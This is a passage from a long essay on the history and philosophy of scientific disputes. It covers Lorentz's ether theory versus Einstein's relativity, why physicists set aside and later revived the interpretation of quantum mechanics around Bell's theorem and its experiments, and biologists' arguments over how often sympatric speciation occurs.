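Another view is that Lorentz and Einstein only used words differently. *Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical* (2003) defends the claim in its title, and a companion paper, *Does special relativity theory tell us anything new about space and time?*, argues that the theories make claims about different features of the world, so each side could accept the other's claims. Chalmers's test for verbal disputes partly supports this view. If the word "length" is banned, both sides can agree that the course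 in the example is 6.4 kilometres by the standards of someone at rest in the ether and 8 by those of someone in the laboratory. But they still disagree about whether either person is really at rest. Lorentz thought one of them could be, while Einstein thought the question had no meaning.

### Why physicists chose Einstein's version

Predictions could not decide the matter, so it was settled on other grounds. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) lists economy and explanatory power among the grounds people have offered.

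*Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (Janssen 2002) gives the most convincing explanation. In Lorentz's theory, each law of nature happens to be Lorentz invariant and each case needs its own explanation, whereas in Einstein's, all the laws share this property because it belongs to space and time themselves. Janssen describes this as a common-cause argument. A teacher who receives identical essays from two pupils similarly suspects a shared source instead of looking for a separate reason for each.

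Einstein's own example was a magnet and a loop of wire. Moving either towards the other produces a current in the wire, and the size of the current depends only on their relative motion. Lorentz treated these as two different processes, depending on which object moved through the ether, that happened to produce the same current, while Einstein treated them as one process seen from two points of view. The example opens Einstein's 1905 paper, so its first readers could have appreciated the strength of Janssen's argument long before Janssen stated it.

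One possible reply is Lorentz's suggestion that the forces between molecules might act through the ether as electric forces do, which would make the ether the common cause. This was reasonable in the 1890s, but physicists have since discovered the nuclear forces, which are also Lorentz invariant. A defender of the ether has to extend the suggestion to each new force, whereas Einstein's theory already requires them all to be Lorentz invariant.

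Elie Zahar gave a different explanation in 1973. He denied that Lorentz had merely patched his theory to fit the experiments, and argued that Einstein's approach won because it was more fertile. It led to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In November 1915, Einstein used that theory to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades.

Paul Feyerabend complained that Zahar's account never said what the core of Einstein's programme was. Arthur Miller and Kenneth Schaffner found many historical mistakes in it. Zahar replied, and Miller (1986), in *Postscript*, called the points in that reply substantively incorrect. Janssen adds that Lorentz had made good use of the same mathematics. In 1895 Lorentz derived the fraction of its speed that moving water gives to light, twelve years before Max von Laue's celebrated derivation from relativity.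 In 1899 he obtained a change to Newton's second law that people usually credit to Max Planck's work in 1906. The dates are also a problem for Zahar's account, because many German theorists had adopted special relativity before 1915.

Janssen also says that Mercury has nothing to do with the choice between Lorentz and Einstein. That seems too strong. Special relativity is a limiting case of general relativity, so evidence for general relativity may support special relativity even if special relativity does not predict it. Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, argues in general terms that such indirect evidence can favour Einstein. He thinks simplicity and similar virtues cannot by themselves settle the choice objectively. Aguilar Sandoval (2022), in *Scientific Measurement and the Case of Einstein vs Lorentz*, proposes that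 Einstein also succeeded because he used the stability of measurements of the speed of light.

In 1908 Hermann Minkowski made Einstein's version easier to picture and use by recasting it as geometry, in which observers who disagree about distances and times still agree about a combination of them. In the boat example, the round trip takes 4 hours for someone at rest in the ether, and in that time light travels 20 kilometres and the laboratory moves 12. For someone in the laboratory the trip takes 3.2 hours, light travels 16 kilometres and the laboratory does not move. The square of light's distance minus the square of the laboratory's is the same for both, since 20² − 12² = 16² − 0². Physicists could now treat Lorentz invariance as a fact about the shape of spacetime, much as the rules for rotating a map are facts about a flat surface.

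Lorentz and Einstein shared the same equations but interpreted them differently. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, argues that the true revolution was Maxwell's electrodynamics and that special relativity was its necessary expression. That may underrate the change in the idea of time, which Lorentz did not make even though he had the equations for it.

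### Those who kept the ether, or part of it

Lorentz believed in the ether until he died in 1928. His main argument was that an electric or magnetic field must be a state of something. Janssen thinks this argument is better than its reputation, because some philosophers still use much the same reasoning to argue that the points of spacetime must exist for fields to have values there. Poincaré still described light as vibrations of the ether as late as 1912. According to *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier*, he thought that physicists who adopted the new conventions did so for convenience.

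Einstein himself brought back the word "ether" in his inaugural lecture at Leiden, Lorentz's university, in October 1920, published as *Ether and the Theory of Relativity* (1920). He said that general relativity has an ether in the sense that space has physical properties, which vary from place to place and affect how clocks and measuring rods behave. But this ether has no parts that can be followed through time, and it makes no sense to say that it moves or stands still. Einstein had conceded to Lorentz that empty space is not nothing, but he still rejected absolute rest.

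The physicist John Bell defended Lorentz's style of explanation in a 1976 essay on teaching relativity. He imagined an electron circling an atomic nucleus and used Maxwell's equations to calculate that, as the nucleus slowly picks up speed, the orbit flattens in the direction of motion and the electron takes longer to go round. Bell thought students who saw this would understand that moving rods shrink because of the forces inside them, but he did not ask them to believe in the ether.

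The philosopher Harvey Brown turned this into a general position in a 2005 book. He argues that the laws governing matter explain the geometry of spacetime, rather than the reverse. This reverses Janssen's explanation and leaves unexplained why all the laws should share one symmetry. But Brown, too, does without an absolute state of rest. Bradley points out that both sides can agree that Einstein's theory explains more than Lorentz's, because in Lorentz's theory the symmetry of the laws does not match that of space and time.

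### Whether superfluity is a verdict

Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know how the Earth moves relative to the ether. Experiments ruled out the theories that implied a measurable answer, Fresnel's stationary ether and the ether with contraction alone, but not Lorentz's finished theory, because in it the Earth's speed through the ether can never be measured.

Einstein's remark does not fill that gap, because scientists can do without things that exist. In the 1890s the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued that science could manage without atoms by describing everything in terms of energy. He changed his mind about fifteen years later, when measurements, including those of tiny particles jostling in water, convinced him that atoms were real. His mistake was discovered because atoms have testable consequences. Lorentz's ether has no testable consequences beyond those of special relativity,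 so no experiment could show in the same way whether it exists.

Janssen's argument comes close to settling the dispute, since it gives a reason to think that Lorentz's state of rest does not exist, not just that it is unnecessary. But physicists had dropped the ether decades before he set it out. For most of them, the dispute ended by reframing. They stopped asking what light travels through and how fast the Earth moves through it, and started asking which symmetries the laws of nature have. They lost no predictions, but they gave up Lorentz's demand for something that carries the field, which Einstein met only in part.

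### Preferred frames that experiments can test

Michelson and Morley had also hoped to learn how the solar system moves through space. Astronomers now measure its speed at about 370 kilometres a second relative to the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. This radiation is not an ether, because people in a sealed laboratory would find the same laws of physics whatever their steady speed through it.

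Some theorists have asked whether that is exactly true. In 2001 Ted Jacobson and David Mattingly proposed Einstein-aether theory, in which a field defines a state of rest at every point in space and time. Like the old ether, the field makes one state of motion special. But light does not need it as a medium, matter and gravity can change it, and it generally has measurable effects. Some versions of quantum mechanics that agree with the standard predictions also make one state of motion special.

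One of these effects is on the speed of gravitational waves, which in most versions of the theory differs from the speed of light. In August 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two neutron stars that had merged about 130 million light years away, and satellites recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later. Over that distance, such a small gap means the two speeds differ by at most a few parts in a million billion. The theory has four adjustable constants, and this result requires the sum of two of them to be almost exactly zero. Measurements of the Moon's orbit and of pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses, require a second sum of two constants to be very small. Observations limit one part of the remaining freedom in the constants only loosely, and another part hardly at all. Tighter limits could not rule the theory out completely, because it makes the same predictions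 as general relativity when all four constants are zero.

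## Why physicists stopped arguing about what quantum mechanics means, and why they resumed

Quantum mechanics is the theory physicists use to describe atoms, electrons and light. Its founders worked out the basic mathematics between 1925 and 1927, and it has passed every experimental test since. They also argued about what the mathematics describes. After about 1945 most physicists dropped that argument, some because they believed the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had settled it and others because they thought it was not physics. They began to take it up again around 1970, after John Bell, a physicist from Belfast, found that an experiment could answer part of the question.

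### The measurement problem

Physicists describe a quantum system by its *wavefunction*, from which they calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Suppose a photon, a particle of light, meets a polarising filter. Call the result 1 if the photon passes and 0 if it does not. Physicists write |1⟩ for a photon that is certain to pass and |0⟩ for one that is certain not to. The theory also allows a *superposition* of the two, such as

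(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2,

which gives each result half the time.

Textbooks give two rules for how a wavefunction changes. While nobody measures the system, the wavefunction changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures the system, the wavefunction jumps at random to |0⟩ or |1⟩, which physicists call collapse.

Schmid, Yīng and Leifer (2025), in *Copenhagenish interpretations of quantum mechanics*, work through the conflict between these rules. A measuring device consists of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation ought to apply to it too. A good device shows 0 for a system in |0⟩ and 1 for a system in |1⟩. The equation is linear, which means that a sum of two starting states leads to the sum of the two final ones. A system that starts in the superposition therefore ends up, together with the device, in the state

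(|0⟩|device shows 0⟩ + |1⟩|device shows 1⟩)/√2.

This state contains both results, but under the second rule the device shows only one. The measurement problem is to explain when each rule applies, or how both can be right.

*What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) sets out five broad answers. In the Copenhagen interpretation, named after Bohr's university, observers and their instruments belong to the ordinary classical world, and a particle has definite properties only when somebody measures it. Critics complain that its supporters never explain exactly what counts as a measurement.

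In *pilot-wave theory*, particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction guides them. Louis de Broglie proposed the theory in 1927 and the American physicist David Bohm revived it in 1952. A drawback is that an action in one place can instantly affect a particle far away.

Hugh Everett's *many-worlds* interpretation of 1957 keeps the Schrödinger equation and drops collapse. When a measurement has two possible results, both occur, in different branches of the universe, and a different copy of the observer sees each one. This makes it hard to say what it means for one result to be more probable than the other.

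*Collapse theories*, from the 1980s, alter the Schrödinger equation so that wavefunctions collapse by themselves, very rarely for a single particle but almost at once for anything as large as a measuring device.

In *epistemic*, or information-based, interpretations, the wavefunction represents what somebody knows or expects. Collapse is then no more mysterious than a card player revising their expectations when they see the next card. But these interpretations give little or no description of the photon before it reaches the filter.

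Collapse theories make slightly different predictions from standard quantum mechanics. The other four approaches match its predictions for every experiment anyone knows how to do, much as Lorentz's ether theory matches those of special relativity.

### An answer with authority behind it

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics leaves something out. They imagined two particles that interact and then move far apart. By measuring one, a physicist can predict with certainty what a measurement of the other will show. If nothing done to the first particle can affect the distant second one, the second must already have had the predicted property. The wavefunction does not include that property, so there must be further facts, called *hidden variables*. Bohr replied within months, and most physicists assumed he had won, though few examined the argument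 closely.

They also believed that hidden variables were impossible, because the mathematician John von Neumann had published a proof in 1932. In quantum mechanics, if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages. Von Neumann assumed that the individual values set by hidden variables would have to add up in the same way. But a measurement of an electron's spin gives +1 or −1 in any direction, in suitable units, and the quantity for the diagonal direction is the sum of the horizontal and vertical ones divided by √2. If the hidden values for those two are each +1 or −1, the formula gives 0 or ±√2 for the diagonal, never ±1. This shows only that individual hidden values do not add up as averages do, and there was no good reason to require that they should.

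The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the weakness in von Neumann's proof in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. Bohm's theory of 1952 was a working example of the kind of theory the proof had supposedly ruled out. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) describes its reception. Wolfgang Pauli called it "artificial metaphysics", and Werner Heisenberg called it an "ideological superstructure". Albert Messiah wrote in an influential 1958 textbook that experiments could no longer decide the controversy and that it now belonged to the philosophy of science. The critics had a point, since Bohm's theory made no new predictions and he and his allies mostly claimed philosophical advantages for it.

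The position they defended was less uniform than its name suggests. Heisenberg introduced the term "Copenhagen interpretation" only around 1955. In *The Quantum Dissidents*, a review of a later book by Freire, Seth (2016) notes that Bohr's collaborator Léon Rosenfeld objected to the term because it implied that there were other interpretations.

### Bohr did not shut up

People often sum up the Copenhagen interpretation as "shut up and calculate". The physicist David Mermin coined the phrase and later disowned it as a "childishly brusque dismissal" of a subtle view. Schmid and colleagues argue that it describes Bohr and Heisenberg very badly, since both wrote about interpretation at great length. Bohr once argued with Erwin Schrödinger until Schrödinger fell ill, and kept arguing with him while he was in bed.

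The phrase fits *instrumentalism* better, the attitude that a theory is a tool for predicting observations and that physicists need not ask what lies behind them. An instrumentalist can leave open whether quantum mechanics is the whole truth, but Schmid and colleagues define the modern descendants of Copenhagen partly by the claim that no deeper description exists. That is a strong claim about the world, and Einstein rejected it.

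Such views also have consequences that might alarm a practical physicist. Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who makes a measurement inside a closed laboratory. The friend sees a 0 and updates the wavefunction. Wigner, outside, applies the Schrödinger equation to the friend and the laboratory together and gets a superposition. One of them would be wrong if the wavefunction were a property of the system, but both can be right if it expresses an observer's expectations. Schmid and colleagues conclude that, on that view, nobody may combine the two descriptions in one argument. Some interpretations justify this restriction by making a measurement result a fact only for the observer who obtained it.

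### Larger classes, less philosophy

David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, has the best evidence on why American physicists stopped discussing what quantum mechanics means. They discussed it often in the 1930s. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes Robert Oppenheimer's course at Berkeley, where conceptual questions took up nearly a fifth of the lecture notes. Examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students to discuss the nature of observation. But in 1953 a Caltech student complained that the effort he had "invested in analysis of paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless in the exam, which consisted of standard calculations.

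Between those dates the classes had grown. Oppenheimer had taught about two dozen students at a time. By the mid-1950s a first-year graduate course in quantum mechanics usually had 40 to 60, and at Berkeley and MIT more than 100. Some departments stayed small, so large and small courses from the same years can be compared. *Cold War Classroom*, a set of lecture slides (Kaiser 2020), reports that courses with a philosophical style averaged about 13 students and spent 12.8% of their content on interpretation, while courses with a pragmatic style averaged about 39 students and spent 2.6%.

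Textbooks changed in the same direction. Leonard Schiff and David Bohm, who had both studied with Oppenheimer, each published a textbook soon after the war. Schiff introduced the Schrödinger equation on page 21, while Bohm introduced it on page 191, after several chapters on concepts. Reviewers praised both books, but Schiff's went through three editions and no publisher reissued Bohm's in his lifetime. This comparison is weaker evidence than the lecture notes, because Bohm had lost his post at Princeton and left the country after refusing to name names to a congressional committee. But Kaiser also counted 6,261 homework problems in all 33 American graduate textbooks on the subject from 1949 to 1979, and found that only about a tenth asked students to discuss anything in words.

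Physicists outside the United States were still working on the puzzles, which suggests that Americans had not stopped arguing because the puzzles were solved. There is also evidence against the idea that weapons work made physicists practical. Lothar Nordheim had been a section chief at the Oak Ridge uranium laboratory and was about to join the hydrogen bomb project, yet he devoted much of his 1950 course for a dozen students at Duke University to the paradoxes. Kaiser also found no connection between the style of a department's courses and the jobs its students took.

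The strongest evidence that large classes had pushed questions of interpretation out of physics teaching is that those questions returned when enrollments fell. Stanford admitted 37 graduate students in physics in 1969 and 16 in 1972. That year, 40% of the problems on its general exam included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the earlier share. Textbooks with long lists of discussion questions appeared within a few years. Smaller classes would not have revived the subject if physicists had simply outgrown it, although the general mood of the early 1970s may also have helped.

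Class size explains less about Europe. In Western Europe, enrolments put little pressure on teachers and textbooks kept their long philosophical sections, yet physicists who questioned the accepted view still met resistance. Many European students learned that the question of what quantum mechanics means was already settled, whereas American students had no time to consider it.

### What dissent cost

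In 1966 Klaus Tausk, a young Brazilian physicist at a research centre in Trieste, circulated a paper criticising a theory of measurement that Rosenfeld had praised. Seth recounts that Tausk's adviser refused to attend his thesis defence, the examiners nearly failed him, and his career faltered. Politics made matters worse. Otto Frisch, a physicist and relative, wrote to Tausk's father that people in the West who doubted the orthodox view were suspected of communism. He added that this division made little sense, because Rosenfeld, the orthodox view's fiercest defender, was a communist.

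John Clauser became interested in Bell's work as a doctoral student at Columbia University. His supervisor advised him to avoid "philosophical" topics, according to Nautilus' *They Probed Quantum Entanglement While Everyone Shrugged*. When Clauser proposed a test at Berkeley, Eugene Commins, whose apparatus he wanted to adapt, told him that thousands of experiments had already proved the point. Charles Townes, an inventor of the laser, had to persuade Commins to help. After the experiment succeeded, Clauser's old teachers at Columbia told him to "go do some real physics", he recalled in a Caltech interview. He had trouble finding a permanent post, and said the Lawrence Livermore laboratory hired him only because the work had shown he was a reasonably talented experimenter.

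Freire tells similar stories about other physicists. Edward Fry of Texas A&M University applied for money to run a Bell test, and the reviewers replied, in effect, that the National Science Foundation should not waste funds on it. Bell worked mainly on particle physics and accelerators. When the French physicist Alain Aspect came to him in the 1970s with a plan for an experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position.

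The growth in student numbers also hurt the careers of some physicists who worked on foundations, even without any hostility toward them. In the early 1950s Berkeley let a young theorist go although he was good at research and teaching. He worked on difficult foundational points in quantum field theory, and the department, which had more than 200 graduate students, needed people whose research would yield manageable thesis topics.

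Dissent was safer for people who had protection. Abner Shimony, who had a doctorate in philosophy as well as one in physics, did not depend on physicists alone for a job. Wigner, who won a Nobel Prize in 1963, defended younger colleagues against Rosenfeld. In *Quantum dissidents*, Freire (2009) profiled nine physicists active around 1970 and judged theirs a story of success. But people who were advised to work on something else, and did, left no papers on the subject, so a history of those who persisted probably understates the harm done by discouraging this work.

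### Bell's theorem

Bell had admired Bohm's theory since 1952 and wanted to know whether a hidden-variable theory could avoid its instantaneous influences. In a paper dated 1964, he proved that none could if the predictions of quantum mechanics are correct. Most experimenters use the version of his result from a 1969 paper by Clauser, Michael Horne, Shimony and Richard Holt, known by their initials as CHSH.

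A source repeatedly sends one photon of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart. Alice sets her polarising filter at one of two angles and gets a result *A* or *A*′. Bob does the same and gets *B* or *B*′. Each result is +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it does not. Suppose that every photon carries a fixed result for each angle, and that Alice's choice of angle has no effect on Bob's results or his on hers. For each pair, let

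*S* = *AB* + *AB*′ + *A*′*B* − *A*′*B*′ = *A*(*B* + *B*′) + *A*′(*B* − *B*′).

If *B* and *B*′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. So *S* is always +2 or −2. Its average must therefore lie between −2 and 2, and so must the four averages of the products, combined in the same way. Alice and Bob cannot measure all four quantities on one pair, but they can estimate the average of each product by choosing their angles at random over many pairs. Adding randomness at each end does not change the limit, because such a model is equivalent to a mixture of fixed lists.

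Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value for photons in the state

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2,

which has the same form as the state of system and device in the measurement problem. Schrödinger called such states *entangled*. For this one, the average product of the two results is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. Let Alice use 0° and 45°, and Bob 22.5° and −22.5°. Three of the four combinations differ by 22.5° and give cos 45°, or about 0.71. The fourth, *A*′ with *B*′, differs by 67.5° and gives cos 135°, or about −0.71. Its minus sign in the formula turns it positive, so the total is 4/√2, which equals 2√2 or about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum state can exceed this.

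The test depends on the angles between the filters. Carl Kocher and Commins had measured pairs of photons at Berkeley in 1967, and Kocher told Clauser that the test had already been done, according to *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. But Kocher and Commins had set their filters only at 0° and 90° to each other, where the photons' results always match or always differ, and fixed lists of results can reproduce that pattern.

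### The experiments from 1972 to 2022

Clauser hoped to overthrow quantum mechanics. Shimony put the odds at a million to one against his succeeding. At Berkeley, Clauser and Stuart Freedman excited calcium atoms, each of which gave off a pair of photons, and collected data for 200 hours. They used a variant of the inequality in which fixed results give at most 0.25 and quantum mechanics predicts 0.301. In 1972 they reported 0.300, with an uncertainty of 0.008.

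At Harvard, Holt and Francis Pipkin used mercury atoms and got the opposite result, measuring 0.216, with an uncertainty of 0.013, where quantum mechanics predicted 0.266. Clauser then repeated their experiment, and his result agreed with quantum mechanics. So did the result that Fry and Randall Thompson got in 1976, using a laser that shortened the experiment to 80 minutes. The Harvard result was almost certainly an error.

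Anyone who wanted to keep fixed results could still appeal to loopholes, or gaps in the experiments. One was that the filters stayed in place during each run, so an unknown signal might have passed between the two sides. In 1982 Aspect, Jean Dalibard and Gérard Roger used fast switches to send each photon to one of two filters while it was in flight. The results still exceeded the limit by five standard deviations. In another of Aspect's experiments, with fixed filters, *S* came to 2.697, close to the 2.70 that quantum mechanics predicted for that imperfect equipment.

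Aspect's switches were periodic rather than random, and his detectors missed most of the photons, so those they detected might have been unrepresentative. Anton Zeilinger's group dealt with the first loophole in 1998, with random switching and detectors 400 metres apart. In 2015 three teams, in the Netherlands, Austria and the United States, each closed both loopholes in a single experiment.

Some earlier event could still have influenced both the particles and the choice of angles. In 2018 Kaiser and an international team used light from distant quasars to set the angles. According to MIT News' *How growth of the scientific enterprise influenced a century of quantum physics*, that light was 8 billion years old, so any such influence would have had to act before the light was emitted. Nobody can exclude an influence that goes back to the Big Bang, but anyone who takes that possibility seriously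 has reason to doubt almost any controlled experiment.

Clauser, Aspect and Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work.

### What the experiments settled

Experiments have now ruled out local hidden-variable theories, which give every particle fixed measurement results and forbid influences between distant places. Clauser has said that "Bohr was right, and Einstein was wrong", which is more than the experiments show. They refute the kind of completion of quantum mechanics that Einstein wanted, but do not show that Bohr was right to think no completion exists.

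Several interpretations of quantum mechanics are compatible with the results of Bell tests. Pilot-wave theory is compatible because its particles influence one another at a distance, and it predicts the same maximum CHSH value, 2√2, as standard quantum mechanics. Many-worlds is compatible because it does not give a measurement a single result, and Copenhagen and epistemic views are because their supporters do not assign results to measurements nobody makes. The measurement problem remains as unresolved as it was in 1935.

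Messiah was therefore half wrong when he wrote that experiments had nothing more to contribute. Bell's proof takes a few lines of algebra and uses quantum predictions that date from before the war. Somebody could have found it in the 1930s, or at the latest in 1952, when Bohm's theory showed that von Neumann's proof had to be missing something. The tests would still have had to wait for suitable light sources and detectors, so the pause in the debate may have delayed them by only a few years.

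### How the subject became respectable

Bell's proof did not revive the debate by itself. By Freire's count, only three papers had cited it before 1969, and one was Bell's own. Seth lists three explanations for the revival that Freire considers: new instruments, new ideas, and the political and cultural climate of the time. Kaiser recounts in Physics Today that Clauser helped found the Fundamental Fysiks Group, an informal discussion group in 1970s Berkeley. Kaiser also points to the collapse of the job market for physicists in the early 1970s. People with no prospect of a conventional career had less to lose by working on neglected questions.

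These explanations fit together fairly well, but Bell's theorem has to come first, because dissidents in the 1950s also had spare time but had nothing to measure. After Aspect's experiments, even physicists uninterested in philosophy could see that there was something to study. Richard Feynman, who had once refused to discuss hidden variables with Clauser, heard Aspect lecture at Caltech in 1984 and wrote to tell him that the talk was excellent.

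Then entanglement became useful. In 1991 Artur Ekert proposed a way to send secret keys with pairs of entangled photons. The two users measure their photons at various angles and compare some of the results to calculate *S*, the quantity Bell's successors had devised to test a philosophical idea. If an eavesdropper has already measured the photons, the photons behave as if they had fixed results, and *S* drops to 2 or below. If *S* is near 2√2, the users know that nobody else has the key. Quantum computers also depend on entanglement, and from the mid-1990s governments and companies paid for research on both technologies.

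This made entanglement a respectable research subject and, to a lesser extent, the interpretation of quantum mechanics too. Engineers building a quantum computer need to keep its parts entangled, but they don't need to know whether there are many worlds. In 2024 Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google Quantum AI, suggested that the speed of the company's Willow chip supports the idea that computation occurs in parallel universes. The other interpretations predict the same speed, so the chip's performance is no reason to prefer his.

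### Rivals that experiments can test

In 1966 Bohm and Jeffrey Bub proposed a theory with hidden variables that took about a tenth of a trillionth of a second to settle down after each measurement. If they were right, two measurements made closer together than that should have given results that conflicted with quantum mechanics. Costas Papaliolios at Harvard passed light through very thin polarisers, one after another, and found no conflict. Bohm answered that the time had been "just a guess". Papaliolios replied that Bohm deserved credit for naming a figure, because otherwise he could always have retreated to a shorter time.

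Supporters of collapse theories are in the same position. In the best-known theory, published by Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber in 1986, a single particle collapses on average once in about 300 million years. A measuring device with 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million collapses a second, and because its particles are entangled, one collapse is enough to give the whole device a definite position. Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber chose the rate to fit existing observations, so supporters can lower it if an experiment rules out the current value. But if they lowered it too far, the theory would no longer explain why devices show definite results.

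Some experiments test whether superposition has a limit. In 2025 physicists in Vienna reported interference, the typical sign of a superposition, with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. At the rate proposed in 1986, such a cluster would collapse only about once in 2,000 years, so the result excludes only theories with much faster collapse.

Another kind of test looks for side effects of collapse, which should jostle charged particles and make them give off faint radiation. In 2020 a team using a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found far less radiation than predicted by the simplest version of Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose's theory that gravity causes collapse. More complicated versions have not been ruled out. No experiment has found evidence for any change to the Schrödinger equation.

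Pilot-wave theory is harder to test because it reproduces the standard predictions. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Gibney's article, reports that in July 2025 physicists who had measured how fast particles tunnel through a barrier argued that the speed did not fit Bohm's theory. If the theory predicts the same detector readings as quantum mechanics, the disagreement must be about how to infer a speed from those readings, and the result cannot refute the theory.

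### What physicists tell pollsters

Gibney's article reports the largest survey on the subject. In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a centenary meeting on Heligoland to take part. It received just over 1,100 replies. Earlier polls were much smaller. *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) reviews four of them and adds a new one from Czech research institutions.

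| Poll | Respondents | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 people at a workshop in Maryland | Copenhagen 27%, many-worlds 17% |
| 2011 | 33 people at a conference in Austria | Copenhagen first |
| 2013 | 76 people at a conference in Germany | Pilot-wave 63%, Copenhagen 4% |
| 2016 | 149 physicists at eight universities | Copenhagen 39%, no preference 36% |
| Czech poll | 30 researchers who answered this question | Copenhagen first |
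| Nature, 2025 | About 1,100 researchers | Copenhagen 36%, epistemic 17%, many-worlds 15% |

The conference polls of 2011 and 2013 show how much the results depend on who is invited. The organisers of the 2013 meeting had mostly invited people who sympathised with realist views such as Bohm's. Max Tegmark, who ran the 1997 poll, took its results as a sign that physicists were gradually changing their minds. Jedlička and colleagues find no such trend, and the two broadest polls, in 2016 and 2025, also show none in support for the Copenhagen interpretation. Support for epistemic views rose from about 7% to 17% between those two, but they used different categories. About one in fourteen of the people contacted for Nature's 2025 poll replied, and those who care about interpretation were probably the most likely to reply.

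Physicists who accept the label "Copenhagen" also disagree about what the wavefunction is. Of those who chose it in Nature's survey, 63% thought the wavefunction was just information about probabilities and 29% thought it represented something real. Nearly half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, but support was lowest, at 20%, among people who had done research on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Carlo Rovelli, who has his own interpretation, said that somebody who uses quantum mechanics in the laboratory every day doesn't need to go beyond Copenhagen, but that it is not enough for more searching thought experiments.

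Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances. One would expect roughly these answers from people who had set the dispute aside without settling it, and for many of them that attitude does no harm. Renato Renner, who works on foundations in Zurich, said that nobody would have a quantum computer if everyone were like him.

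But few of them think the question is meaningless. In the same survey, 86% said attempts to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way are valuable, and 58% expected experiments to help decide between interpretations. Almost half said physics departments give the foundations of quantum mechanics too little attention, while 5% said too much.

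## Disputes in biology about how often a cause operates

In evolutionary biology, opponents often agree that all the proposed causes are real and argue about how much each one explains, whereas supporters of rival interpretations of quantum mechanics think the other interpretations are wrong. A male bird's showy plumage, for example, may have evolved because it shows females that he has good genes, or because females happened to like it. Biologists have good models of both processes and have argued for decades about which produced more of the displays in nature.

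*Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick, 2024) defines a *relative-frequency controversy* as a dispute about what proportion of cases a theory explains, when it explains some but not all of them. Biologists rarely settle such disputes and usually lose interest, often after decades of intense disagreement. The philosopher Beatty (1997), in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?*, explains that biology has so many of them because it has few or no laws and evolution depends on accidents of history, so several theories may each be true of some cases.

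### New species with and without a barrier

A population can split into two species when a barrier such as a mountain range divides it. The two halves accumulate different mutations until they can no longer interbreed. Biologists call this *allopatric* speciation. In *sympatric* speciation, a new species forms without such a barrier.

Until the 1940s, biologists accepted that new species could form with or without a geographic barrier. Ernst Mayr then began to argue that a barrier was almost always necessary. He reasoned that as long as animals can meet and mate, interbreeding will mix the genes of any groups that start to diverge. He did not say that speciation without a barrier, called sympatric speciation, was impossible, but he rejected the reported cases and attacked the models. In 1963 he called geographic speciation the "almost exclusive mode" among animals, and by then most biologists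 agreed.

Work by Thoday and Gibson in 1962 and by John Maynard Smith in 1966 kept open the possibility that one species could split into two in the same place. If an insect lives on two kinds of fruit, and insects suited to either fruit do better than those in between, selection can maintain both types. If each type also comes to prefer mates of its own kind, the two can become separate species. But in these models, this happened only under very narrow conditions. Other biologists strongly disputed Guy Bush's 1969 argument that fruit flies had formed new species this way.

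One obstacle to sympatric speciation was recombination, the reshuffling of genes in each generation. If one gene suits a fly to apples and another makes it prefer apple-type mates, the offspring of mixed pairs often inherit one without the other, and the types become less distinct. But the two genes may lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both. Or the flies may mate on the fruit they feed on, so a single preference determines both where they feed and which flies they mate with. In the 1980s William Rice, Alexey Kondrashov, and Diehl and Bush published models in which the conditions for sympatric speciation were less restrictive than biologists had supposed.

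Later, researchers used DNA to identify actual cases of species forming without a geographical barrier, and the argument turned to how common they were. Cichlid fish in Lake Victoria are a well-known example. According to the leading hypothesis, groups of them settled in different parts of the lake, where different eyes and colours were an advantage, and mated mostly with their neighbours, so they lived apart without a physical barrier between them. Deaven notes in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology* that such cases led biologists to recognise mechanisms between the two pure types, speciation with full geographical separation and speciation with none.

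By 2002 some biologists were questioning the distinction between sympatric and allopatric speciation, and in 2006 and 2012 others urged their colleagues to stop sorting cases into these two types. Kovaka and Novick add that estimating how often sympatric speciation occurs is difficult and frustrating, which is another reason to turn to other questions.

The original question got a rough answer. Deaven expects allopatric speciation to be much more frequent across all living things, as Mayr thought. But sympatric speciation is far more common among fish in lakes with many closely related species than it is overall, so Mayr was wrong to treat it as negligible everywhere. Biologists still have no overall percentage, and an exact one may not exist if there is no sharp line between having a barrier and not having one.

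### The classical/balance dispute

In the 1950s, biologists also argued about how much genetic variation a species contains. Animals carry two copies of most genes. Hermann Muller and other supporters of the *classical* position thought that the two copies are nearly always the same, because selection removes inferior versions. Theodosius Dobzhansky and other supporters of the *balance* position thought that many genes exist in several versions, which selection preserves because individuals with two different versions do best. Bruce Wallace, on the balance side, claimed that a fruit fly has two different versions of half its genes.

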